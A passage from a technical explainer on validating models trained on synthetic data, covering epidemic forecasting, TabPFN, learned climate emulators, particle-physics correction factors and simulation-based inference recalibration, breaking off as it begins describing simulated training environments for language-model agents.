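| Relative WIS, neural network | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.63 |
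| 90% interval coverage, mechanistic model | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 90% interval coverage, neural network | 55% | 32% | 39% |

Both models were far better than the baseline of repeating the latest weekly count on the synthetic outbreaks, but far worse than it in London. Without a baseline, the study would have reported only that the network's WIS was 32% lower than the mechanistic model's, and a reader might have concluded that the network was useful.

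The synthetic tests were easy because the researchers generated the outbreaks with essentially the same equations that both models used. Neither those equations nor the models included lockdowns or changes in behaviour. Both models overestimated deaths as London's epidemic grew and peaked. Their forecasts were about twice the actual number one week ahead, and four to seven times the actual number three to four weeks ahead. These results come from one wave in one city, and they do not show how well a full forecasting system would have done, because the researchers kept the models simple to compare the two approaches.

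Mantis's simulator does include interventions that reduce contacts, which may help explain why it did better on COVID-19. But the two studies used different places, periods and methods, so they cannot isolate the cause.

### Many real tests for one system

Forecasters of new diseases have few real tests, whereas a system that predicts missing values in tables can have hundreds. TabPFN is the best-known table predictor trained on synthetic data. Its developers, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, described it in the 2025 *Nature* paper mentioned earlier. They generate each training table in steps:

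1. Draw a random set of causal relationships between variables.
2. Use them to generate the rows of a table.
3. Hide some of the values in one column.
4. Train the network to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table.

After millions of such tables, a user can give the network a real table with some known answers and some missing ones. The network predicts the missing answers at once, without changing its weights. It approximates

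p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the set of rows with known answers, x is a new row, y is its missing answer, and φ is a possible set of relationships between the columns. In words, it averages the predictions of all the relationships that the generator can produce, giving more weight to those that fit the known rows. This is a form of amortised inference, and it has the same weakness: relationships that the generator never produces get no weight.

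In the *Nature* paper, TabPFN beat other leading methods on average across dozens of real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it did better in about three seconds than a combination of rival methods tuned for four hours. This is much broader evidence than exists for any epidemic forecaster, because each dataset is a separate test of whether the synthetic tables resemble real ones.

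TabPFN may not be the right choice for a particular task even if its average score is high. Suppose it beats a rival by an average of 2 percentage points across 100 datasets, and the difference varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the average is 0.5 points, so the overall advantage is clear. But if the differences are normally distributed, TabPFN will do worse than the rival on about 34% of similar datasets.

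A hospital's data may also differ from the benchmarks. Many benchmarks split each table's rows at random, so the known answers and the ones to be predicted come from the same period. A hospital predicting which patients will return next year has to learn from past patients, and its treatments or record-keeping may have changed since then.

The hospital can check this by running its own backtest, giving both methods the records from before a certain date and comparing their predictions for later patients. Suppose there are 1,000 later patients, exactly one method is right for 10% of them, and TabPFN is 2 percentage points more accurate. The standard error of that difference is about 1 point. A few dozen patients would be too few to choose between the methods, even if TabPFN had won many public benchmarks.

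## Testing when the outcome cannot yet be observed

A water company deciding how large a reservoir to build cannot wait until 2050 to see which climate model was right. *ClimateBench v2.0* sets learned climate models the task of predicting how regional temperature and rainfall in 2050 will differ from their 1995–2014 averages, under given emissions. Nobody can score these predictions yet, so developers test the models on substitutes such as simulated futures, extreme weather, ancient climates and physical laws. Results on each substitute are evidence of how well a model predicts the real future only if some assumption holds.

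### What the models learn, and from what

Some networks replace an entire climate model. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this for as many simulated years as the user wants. It runs roughly 100 times faster than a physics-based model. Other networks replace one component. Google's NeuralGCM uses physical equations to calculate how air moves around the globe, and a network to calculate the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the model's grid.

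Developers train these networks on simulations or on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a weather model. Simulations can cover any level of carbon dioxide but include the errors of the model that produced them. Reanalysis is closer to reality, but it covers only one history and also has errors. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* that ERA5, the reanalysis behind most of these networks, shows the lower tropical atmosphere drying early in the record, which other reanalyses do not confirm.

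### Offline and coupled tests

Developers first test a learned component offline: they give it recorded inputs and compare each output with the right answer. In a coupled test, they run it inside the climate model, where its outputs affect its next inputs and errors can build up. Suppose the error in a temperature follows

eₙ₊₁ = a eₙ + b,

where b is the new error that the component adds at each step, and a is the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks. Two components that each add 0.001 K per half-hour step have the same offline score. If a is 0.99, the error levels off at b/(1 − a) = 0.1 K. If a is 1.01, it reaches about 12 K after ten days.

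*Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-Graining* (Brenowitz and Bretherton, 2019) describes a network that learned the effects of clouds from a detailed simulation. It worked in tests on a single column of air, but full simulations that used it crashed within a few days. The network had learned to rely on conditions more than 10 km up, which correlate with rainfall. Removing those inputs stopped the crashes, although the simulated climate still drifted slowly.

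Stability has improved since then. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports tests of networks based on the winning entries in a public competition. Several different designs ran stably when coupled to a low-resolution climate model. Extra input variables improved every design offline, but their effects varied between designs once coupled. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues ran a learned cloud component for a simulated decade inside the ICON climate model, which required physical constraints and repeated coupled tests.

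A stable run is evidence of a model's stability only over that length of time and in that climate. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, ran a new version of ACE for 1,000 simulated years in each of four climates. Three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, almost all the water in the stratosphere disappeared within a year, and the air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. The cause is still unknown.

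### Perfect-model tests

In a perfect-model test, an existing climate model stands in for reality:

1. Choose a physics-based climate model.
2. Train the network on that model's simulated past only.
3. Have the network predict the future under given emissions.
4. Compare the prediction with the climate model's own simulated future.
5. Repeat with other climate models.

ClimateBench provides data from three models whose climate sensitivities are about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2 K. A network might match one of them by luck, but it is unlikely to match all three unless it can infer from a model's past how strongly that model will warm. However, the benchmark requires testing only on the most sensitive model, so a network that always predicts strong warming could do well on the required test and fail on the other two models.

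*Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2023) reports a larger test of this kind. Under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, its networks predicted the global temperature simulated by 22 climate models for 2081–2098 with an average error of 0.28°C. For each test, the researchers withheld one climate model's simulated future but trained the networks on the others' futures, so the result depends partly on how much climate models resemble each other. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes a stricter test, which trains a new network only on each climate model's past. Its developers used the spread of the errors to set the uncertainty in their real projections. For medium and high emissions, the resulting ranges were at least as wide as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

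Passing a perfect-model test supports the claim that a method can predict a climate's future from its past, provided the climate behaves like the models in the test. If the real climate were one more random draw from the same population as the K models, the method's error on it would exceed all K test errors with probability 1/(K + 1), or about 4% for 22 models. But the real climate is not such a draw, because it contains processes that every climate model simplifies or leaves out, and no perfect-model test includes them.

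### Training on one climate model and testing on others

An emulator trained on one climate model should not be expected to match another model's projections, because the two models respond differently to the same emissions. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence about how well the emulator learned its own model. Testing against a second climate model is more useful for a learned component whose physics should be the same everywhere, such as the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. If the component also works on data from the second model, it has probably learned more than the peculiarities of the first, unless both models use the same code for that process.

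Researchers can also use several climate models to compare training methods. *ClimateSet* (2023) compares four neural network emulators on six climate models and concludes that one climate model is not enough to identify the best emulator. The U-Net had the lowest temperature error on all six, which supports choosing a U-Net for a seventh climate model. Using it for the real climate again requires assuming that the real climate differs from the six models no more than a seventh model would.

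### Holding out the warmest conditions

Developers can withhold the warmest conditions during training and test on them afterwards. This tests extrapolation only if the withheld conditions lie beyond the training cases rather than between them. An earlier version of ACE learned from simulations with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide level, and then reproduced a simulation with three times that level. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) rightly calls this interpolation.

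The same version failed when Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. In the physics-based model it emulated, the stratosphere took about 60 days to cool, and the lower atmosphere warmed slowly with the ocean. In the emulator, the stratosphere finished adjusting in less than 15 days, and the lower atmosphere reached the temperature of a fully warmed world in about 90 days. The emulator's training data included only conditions in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature were in balance.

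Another version, trained on simulations of recent decades, failed a different test. When researchers made the oceans 4 K warmer without changing carbon dioxide, it predicted that the land would cool. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let land warming be

L = aS + bC,

where S is the rise in sea temperature and C is the rise in carbon dioxide, measured in doublings. Suppose that over the training period S was 0.6 K and C was 0.3.

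| | Land warming in training | Land warming if oceans warm by 4 K and CO₂ stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 1.05 K | 6.0 K |
| a = −0.2, b = 3.9 | 1.05 K | −0.8 K |

S and C rose together, so the training data cannot separate a from b, just as early case counts could not separate the two epidemic parameters discussed earlier.

Clark and colleagues separated the effects of ocean warming and carbon dioxide by running nine new five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 K a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. With these simulations added to its training data, the new version of ACE matched the physics-based model's response to 4 K of ocean warming with a typical error of 0.22 K. It also needed less training data than either earlier version. But the target was still a simulation. Nobody can randomise carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere, so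 adding more reanalysis data would not give networks trained on reanalysis the same benefit.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models. All were trained on ERA5, and none had carbon dioxide as an input, because a network can use a steadily rising number to tell the date and memorise when past events happened. With oceans 4 K warmer, three models (ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5) wrongly cooled the land. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to a physics-based model, with extra warming over land. NeuralGCM probably benefited from its physical equations, which simulate heat moving from sea to land. DLESyM may have benefited because it fills in sea temperatures over the continents, and the researchers added the 4 K there too.

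A milder test on real data showed warning signs in the same three models, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5. Baxter and colleagues compared models with the real land temperatures of 2015–2024, which the developers had kept out of training apart from a small overlap for DLESyM. These three fell furthest below the real temperatures, by 0.85 to 1.1 K. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, had already found that AI models produce northern winter temperatures over land like those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

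Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose using the seasons as a stand-in for climate change. Developers train a network on winter, say, and test it on summer. Since summer may simply be harder to predict, they divide the network's error by that of a network trained on summer:

relative error = (error of winter network on summer) / (error of summer network on summer).

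Researchers trained 336 networks to emulate clouds and other small-scale processes, and found that relative error generally rose with the difference between the training and test seasons. To see whether performance across seasons predicts performance under climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to estimate monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, designs that performed better across seasons also performed better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This is useful evidence for choosing between designs, but applying it to 2050 assumes that the physics that matters then already operates in some season today.

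### Holding out the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record has no example. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on all of their reanalysis data and another with every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone removed, then tested both on real Category 5 storms. The two versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones.

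When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some skill in that basin, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* suggests a similar explanation for AI forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. Weather that is unprecedented in one city may therefore be less of a problem for these models than weather that is unprecedented worldwide.

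Newer models forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that one of them, FGN, predicted the tracks of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than a leading physics-based system. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose forecasts for 2023–2025 were as accurate as those that leading systems issued a day or more later. Neither result contradicts Sun and colleagues, because the newer models had strong storms in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* gives a reason to test record-breaking storms separately, since a model can be excellent at forecasting familiar kinds of severe weather and still fail on those. To run that test on the newer models, developers would have to retrain them without the strongest storms, and then assume that the step from Category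 2 to Category 5 resembles the step from the worst storm so far to a worse one.

### Past climates

Ancient climates are the only real examples of an Earth very different from today's. ClimateBench uses three: a warm period 127,000 years ago, the Last Glacial Maximum 21,000 years ago, and a period 6,000 years ago when the Sahara was much wetter. Nobody measured them directly, so the benchmark relies on evidence such as pollen and sea sediments.

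The glacial period is the most useful for finding models that are too sensitive. Carbon dioxide was at about 190 parts per million, compared with 284 before industrialisation, a change of log₂(190/284) = −0.58 doublings. That change alone would eventually cool a model with a sensitivity of 3 K by 1.7 K, and one with a sensitivity of 5 K by 2.9 K. Ice sheets and other changes cooled the planet further, to 5–7 K below present temperatures, and a very sensitive model exaggerates their effect too. Simulations of this period helped researchers trace the high sensitivity of one leading climate model, CESM2, to flaws in its treatment of clouds.

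A model that passes the test has roughly the right response to a large change. Applying that result to 2050 assumes that the processes that amplified past cooling will amplify future warming to a similar degree, even though the pattern of temperature change will differ. The test is also hard to apply to a network trained on reanalysis, which includes only modern ice sheets. A poor result might reflect the unfamiliar ice sheets more than a wrong response to carbon dioxide.

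### Conservation laws and known responses

Some requirements hold in any climate, such as the conservation of energy and water. Even small errors can matter. If a model gains or loses 0.05 mm of water a day, the energy involved is about 1.45 watts per square metre, more than a third of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. ClimateBench also checks for responses that theory and observation support. For example, under strong warming, land must warm more than the ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average.

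Failing such a check is strong evidence against a model, but passing is only weak evidence for it, especially if the developers built the law into the model. Clark and colleagues added a step to the emulator ACE that forces it to conserve energy. When ACE was trained without the new simulations, the step slowed its response to quadrupled carbon dioxide, but the response was still too fast. When ACE was trained with them, it nearly conserved energy even without the step.

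A more informative test is to change one input and check whether the right outputs respond. Baxter and colleagues simulated recent decades with a version of the ACE emulator that was trained on reanalysis and took carbon dioxide as an input. It reproduced the warming of the land. When they held carbon dioxide fixed, the land stopped warming, even though the oceans still warmed as observed. In physics-based models with carbon dioxide and other outside influences fixed, about two-thirds of the land warming remained (0.60 K over 34 years, compared with 0.90 K). If those models divide the warming correctly between the oceans and the outside influences, the emulator reproduced the trend by relying too much on carbon dioxide and too little on ocean warming.

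cBottle-1.3 also showed a clear case of memorisation. Winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months, driven by processes inside the atmosphere. The model's output had a correlation of 0.98 with the real winds during its training period and −0.1 afterwards. It generates each moment independently, using the date and sea temperatures as inputs, so it cannot continue a cycle from earlier winds. A hindcast over the training years would have shown almost perfect agreement with the real winds.

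### Emergent constraints

An emergent constraint uses a collection of climate models to link something scientists can measure now to something they cannot measure yet. *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (2018) cites an early example by Hall and Qu. When snow melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming. Models in which this effect is strong over the seasonal cycle also tend to have a strong effect under climate change, so scientists can measure the seasonal effect and use it to predict the long-term one.

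Let x be the measurable quantity and y the future one. Researchers fit a line through the models,

y = α + βx + ε,

and insert the real measurement of x. If ε has standard deviation σ and the measurement error has standard deviation s, the prediction has a standard deviation of about √(σ² + β²s²), ignoring uncertainty in the line itself. Suppose the models' future warming has a standard deviation of 0.8 K and a correlation of 0.8 with x. Then σ is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.48 K. If measurement error contributes another 0.26 K, the total is 0.55 K, so the constraint has narrowed the uncertainty by almost a third.

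The main objection is that a relationship found across models may not hold in the real world. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) notes that the method depends on differences between imperfect models, usually whichever ones are available. Researchers who test many quantities can also find a relationship by chance. With 20 independent models, about 5 of every 100 irrelevant quantities will have a correlation with future warming stronger than 0.44 in either direction. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) compares published constraints on climate sensitivity and finds that two of them give incompatible answers, so the stated uncertainty of at least one must be too small.

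Defenders reply that researchers should start from a physical theory that predicts the line, then check whether it holds in a later generation of models that were not used to find it. Some published constraints have not clearly passed that check. The 2019 paper argues that the method can still give honest intervals if researchers state how confident they are in the physical argument. The strength of a constraint therefore depends largely on the strength of the theory behind it. In the example above, if the real climate might lie off the models' line by a further 0.5 K, the standard deviation rises to 0.74 K and most of the gain disappears.

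### Models that share code and errors

Constraints and perfect-model tests both treat climate models as separate pieces of evidence. But modelling groups borrow each other's code, tune to the same observations and simplify the same processes. If the errors of n models have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

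independent models. For 20 models with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Similarly, if the 22 models in the perfect-model test were really five models in several near-identical versions, the chance of a real error larger than any in the test would be about 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 23.

Learned models share little code with physics-based ones, but those trained on reanalysis share their training data, so they may not provide independent checks. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five of the models from Henn and colleagues' study with five physics-based ones. The variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 K² for the AI models and 2.18 K² for the others. The researchers think the AI models agreed mainly because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle. This close agreement about the present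 did not carry over to other tests. When the oceans were 2 K warmer, the AI models' variance about doubled, to 1.42 K². Baxter and colleagues found that AI models disagreed two to six times as much as physics-based ones on long-term trends in temperature and humidity.

Learned and physics-based models can agree and still be wrong. Baxter and colleagues found that summer winds over Europe and the North Atlantic strengthened by 3.7 metres per second over 34 years on their index. Every run of every model fell short of that increase, even though the learned models' training data included it.

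Researchers can partly account for errors that climate models share by giving less weight to models that resemble each other, and by excluding all of a model's relatives from training when they test on that model. Weighting has shown promise for particular uses, but two models may produce similar outputs because both are right. Agreement between models is stronger evidence when a separate physical argument supports the result, as it does for land warming faster than the ocean.

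### What another decade of data can settle

Some of the real outcome can already be observed. The historical runs of current-generation physics-based models ended in 2014, and nearly a third of all warming to date has happened since. ClimateBench reserves those years for testing. To estimate how much they help predict warming by 2050, its developers used a detailed climate model as a stand-in for reality and fitted a simple model to its temperature record. With data only up to 2014, high sensitivity and strong cooling from air pollution could still offset each other, as in Mauritsen and Roeckner's experiment. Adding data from 2015–2025 roughly halved the variance of the predicted warming.

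Some existing models, including CanESM5 and UKESM1-0-LL, simulated faster warming over the same decade than was observed. But the decade provides only one observed value for global warming, which partly reflects chance variation, so the benchmark uses it to flag models that are inconsistent with it, not to rank the rest. The regional rainfall predictions that the water company needs will take longer to check.

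## Correcting the trained system with real measurements

When real outcomes show that a trained system errs consistently, its developers can sometimes keep the system and use real measurements to correct its output instead of rebuilding the simulator. Particle physicists do this routinely.

### Correction factors in particle physics

In collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks emerge as narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists who study the Higgs boson need to know which jets came from bottom quarks (b-jets). The ATLAS experiment identifies them with GN2, a neural network trained on simulated jets. The simulation gets some of the network's inputs slightly wrong, and *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) explains that correcting each one is impractical. Physicists instead measure the network's efficiency, the share of real b-jets that it accepts:

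1. Select real collisions that probably produced two top quarks, by requiring one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. A top quark almost always decays into a bottom quark, so this sample is rich in b-jets, and selecting it does not involve GN2.
2. Measure the share of b-jets in the sample that GN2 accepts.
3. Divide it by the share that GN2 accepts in simulation.
4. Use the resulting factor to reweight simulated events in other studies, and include its uncertainty in their results.

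Suppose GN2 accepts 77% of simulated b-jets and 74 ± 1.5% of real ones. The correction factor for accepted b-jets is 0.74/0.77 = 0.96, with an uncertainty of 0.015/0.77 = 0.02. For rejected b-jets, the factor is 0.26/0.23 = 1.13, which keeps the total number of b-jets the same. If the simulation predicts 1,000 events with two accepted b-jets, the corrected prediction is 1,000 × 0.961² = 924. The same measurement error affects both jets, so the relative uncertainty doubles to about 4%, and the corrected prediction is 924 ± 37.

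*Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) reports correction factors between 0.9 and 1.3 for collisions from 2022 and 2023. For the strictest selection, the uncertainty is about 1% for jets with more than 60 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam. The uncertainty reaches 25% for low-momentum jets that score too low for any standard selection. According to the simulation, both jets were b-jets in only about 58% of events in the main sample. The physicists therefore estimated the mix of jet types from the data together with the correction factors, using three samples that contained more of the other types.

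*Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026) describes how the same collaboration measured the factors again in collisions with only one electron or muon. The two sets of b-jet factors agreed well. This time the collaboration also measured how often GN2 mislabels jets from charm quarks as b-jets. At high momentum, real charm jets passed the strictest selection 1.74 times as often as simulated ones, with an uncertainty of 32%.

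These corrections still depend partly on simulation, because the physicists need it to separate b-jets from other jets in the real sample. When they replaced the program that simulates how quarks turn into jets, some b-jet factors changed by up to 26%. They include such changes in the stated uncertainty.

### Where no control sample exists

SureSim, described earlier, corrects one policy's average score under one set of conditions. Physicists, by contrast, reuse their correction factors in studies with a different mix of jets. They assume that the factors do not depend on the process that produced the jets, as *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* states. Both ATLAS measurements used top quarks, so their agreement does not test that assumption. The measurement with two leptons also stops at 400 GeV, and a search for heavy new particles may involve jets well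 above that. For those jets, analysts have to extrapolate and should widen the uncertainty.

Physicists can sometimes build a correction from parts they can measure. A fast-moving heavy particle can decay into several quarks, whose sprays of particles merge into one wide jet with several "prongs". The CMS Collaboration, which runs another experiment at the collider, divides a simulated jet into its prongs and uses real data to correct each prong's radiation pattern. According to *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (2025), this gave the first robust calibration for jets with four or more prongs. The method relies on each prong behaving much as it would in the jets used to derive the correction.

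### Adding noise to the simulator

An inference network returns a whole posterior, so a single correction factor is rarely enough. One simple remedy is to add random noise to the simulated data during training, which makes the network rely less on its inputs.

For the earlier instrument that reads two units too high, the network's 90% intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time. If its developers add noise with variance 4 to the training data, the network learns the posterior N(y/6, 5/6). The intervals then contain the truth 90% of the time, and the mean squared error falls from 1.5 to 0.83. But the intervals are 3.00 units wide, almost as wide as those of a network that doesn't use the reading, which are 3.29 units wide.

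*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* estimates the amount of noise from unlabelled real observations. Both of its error models add normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. For this instrument, the real readings have an average square of 6, compared with 2 in the simulator, so the fitted variance of a constant noise model would be 4. The paper warns that finding the best error model of a given kind does not guarantee coverage. An error model that allowed a constant shift would do better here, because it could remove the offset without widening the intervals.

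*MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested undirected noise, which carries no information about the direction of the simulator's error. It measured what fraction of the gap the noise closed between an uncorrected network and one that knew the exact error. A negative number means the noise made the results worse.

| Task | Gap closed by undirected noise |
|---|---|
| Reaction times | 99% |
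| Epidemic with reporting delays | 97% |
| Benchmark with a complex posterior (SLCP) | 20% |
| Benchmark with two crescent-shaped solutions (Two Moons) | −21% |
| Normal distributions, noise 2.2 times too large | −88% |
| Normal distributions, noise matched to the error | −2% |

They attribute the good results to simulator errors that were small and resembled the added noise, and the poor results on SLCP and Two Moons to larger or rotated errors. Even a 97% improvement can be misleading, because the mean squared error in the epidemic task fell from 40 to about 1, while the network given the exact simulator error achieved 0.002.

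Their own method learns the direction of the error from text, such as the instructions given to participants in an experiment. It closed 87% to 101% of the gap on the same five tasks. To train it, however, they needed simulated outputs matched to the real ones, which they had because they had created the errors themselves.

### Why matching the inputs can make answers worse

Developers can also adjust the real inputs, or the network's summaries of them, until their distribution matches the simulator's. This helps only if the mismatch comes from something the network should ignore. As explained earlier, readings that average 2 instead of 0 cannot show whether the instrument reads too high or the real quantities are higher than the prior assumed. The effects of a correction are very different in the two cases:

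| Why real readings average 2 | No correction | Subtract 2 from readings | Train with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reads 2 too high | Error 1.5, coverage 59% | Error 0.5, coverage 90% | Error 0.83, coverage 90% |
| Real quantities average 2 | Error 1.5, coverage 59% | Error 4.5, coverage 12% | Error 3.5, coverage 42% |

(Errors are mean squared errors, and coverage is for 90% intervals.)

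Subtracting 2 makes the real readings match the simulated ones exactly in both cases. In the second row, it also removes the evidence that the prior was wrong.

In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2025), Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues found the same pattern in a harder task, reconstructing images of handwritten digits from blurred copies. They tried two ways of matching the real and simulated summaries, each at three strengths. One penalised the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them, and the other trained the summaries to keep a classifier from distinguishing real from simulated.

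| Difference from training | Error, no correction | Error, added noise | Error, matched summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another collection (wrong prior) | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.312–0.393 |
| More blur | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.109–0.325 |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 0.326 | 0.176 | 0.207–0.324 |
| Two rows turned black | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.173–0.324 |

With the wrong prior, every correction increased the error, even though matching brought the summaries much closer together. The strongest MMD penalty made the summaries match almost exactly in all four cases, but only by removing nearly all the information in them. In a simpler experiment, the classifier method performed well on simulated data but failed badly on data with more noise than the simulator assumed.

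*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower method, which leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for a summary that fits most of a dataset while limiting the influence of outliers. This suits an instrument with occasional power surges, but it would not help with a constant offset, which shifts every reading and so creates no outliers.

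If the simulator is right but the network handles unusual inputs badly, developers can reweight its posterior samples. Each sample θᵢ receives the weight

wᵢ = p(θᵢ) p(y | θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | y),

where q is the network's posterior. This moves the result towards the posterior of the assumed model, provided that some samples fall in the right region and that the likelihood can be calculated. For a correct network, the ratio is the same for every θ. Training can therefore penalise variation in the ratio on real inputs, which is the idea behind *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025). In its tests with a wrong prior, this approach worked with as few as four unlabelled datasets, while matching and added noise failed. But neither reweighting nor this penalty can correct the instrument's offset, because both trust the simulator's description of the instrument.

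### Learning a correction from real pairs

A few real cases with known answers can show whether the instrument has the offset or the real quantities are higher than expected, which unlabelled readings cannot. Suppose the developers measure ten reference objects whose true θ they know. The average of y − θ will be about 2 if the instrument has the offset and about 0 if the quantities are higher, with a standard error of 1/√10 = 0.32. Subtracting an offset estimated from ten objects gives a mean squared error of 0.525, barely above the 0.5 for a perfectly known offset.

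This works so well because the correction has only one unknown number. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) learn corrections without assuming what form the error takes. They first train a network on 50,000 simulations. For each real observation with known true parameters, they run the simulator with those parameters to produce a simulated counterpart. They then train two more networks together. One turns a real observation into a plausible simulated counterpart, and the other moves the resulting posterior samples towards the true parameters.

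Tests of the method used 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 real pairs. In one task, the network had to use 50 pressure readings to infer the angle of a hatch in the side of a small wind tunnel. Across four tasks, the method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and its advantage was clearest on the physical experiments when there were few pairs. The method also improved with more pairs when the prior was wrong.

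On the wind tunnel task, however, every method had uneven rank histograms even with 1,000 real pairs. Ruhlmann and colleagues suggest that the task may be too hard for these methods, or that they used too few test pairs and posterior samples. The second explanation is weak, because a correct posterior gives even ranks at any sample size, apart from chance variation. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows that a lower average error does not guarantee trustworthy intervals.

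Evenly spread ranks can also be misleading. On a task with normal distributions, a rival method called RoPE had the most evenly spread ranks when there were few pairs. Ruhlmann and colleagues think this is because RoPE leans towards the prior, and a network that returns the prior passes the rank test.

### Conformal recalibration

Conformal recalibration leaves the network's estimates alone and sets the width of its intervals from its real errors. For 90% intervals:

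1. Collect n real cases with known answers that played no part in training or correcting the network.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the network's estimate in each case, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add and subtract that error from each future estimate.

With 19 reference objects, this is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 1.9, a reading of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5 and an interval from −0.4 to 3.4.

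The guarantee does not depend on knowing the simulator's faults. If a new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks when all 20 errors are ordered by size. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error. The method needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% intervals and at least 99 for 99% intervals.

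The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 cases, one calibration set in 20 will give a true coverage below about 77%. With 199 cases, that threshold rises to about 86%.

Arunkumar and colleagues point out that a biased posterior is still biased after conformal recalibration has calibrated its interval. For the instrument with the offset, the interval has to extend about 1.91 on either side of the estimate, which makes it wider than an interval based on the prior alone. Subtracting the offset first reduces this distance to about 1.16. Developers can also use the signed errors to set each end of the interval separately, which shifts the interval as well as resizing it.

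The guarantee also fails if conditions change. If the offset drifts from 2 to 3 after calibration, the 1.91 intervals will cover the truth only about 72% of the time. Regularly measuring a few new reference objects would reveal the drift.

### Dividing a small real set

Every correction uses up real data that could have tested the system. Ruhlmann and colleagues used 20% of each calibration set to monitor training and kept a separate 2,000 pairs for most of their tests, twice as many as their largest calibration set. Few teams have that many. A team with 200 reference objects might divide them at random like this:

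| Use | Objects | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | 100 | Coverage near 90%, measured with a standard error of 3 points |
| Fitting the correction | 60 | 48 to train it and 12 to decide when to stop |
| Setting interval widths | 40 | The 37th smallest error |

The team should first set aside the test objects, choosing how many based on the claim it wants to make. It should also keep all readings of an object in the same set, because otherwise the correction may fit the quirks of objects that appear again in the test. If the objects come from several sites and the system will be used at new ones, the team should reserve whole sites for testing.

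With only 50 objects, each part would be too small. The team can instead choose a simple correction, such as a constant offset, and use cross-validation. It divides the objects into five groups, fits the correction on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. Each of the 50 objects is then used once to test a correction that was fitted without it. The resulting score measures the fitting procedure, not the final correction, which the team fits to all 50 objects. If the team tries several procedures and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be too high, as with the robot checkpoints discussed earlier.

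If the team changes the correction after a failed final test, it needs new test objects.

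## Validating language-model agents trained with simulated users and tools

The corrections in the last section need real cases with known answers, such as reference objects for an instrument. A language-model agent deals with people instead. For example, an airline's agent reads a customer's messages, calls software tools to look up or change bookings, and writes replies until it has handled the request. To train it in simulation, developers must imitate both the customer and the booking system.

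### How the training works

A typical training environment has four parts:

1. A constructed task, such as moving a Friday flight to Sunday for no more than $50, with a database that holds the booking and a set of airline rules.
2. Imitation tools that search and change that database.
3. A second language model, which receives the task as private instructions and plays the customer.
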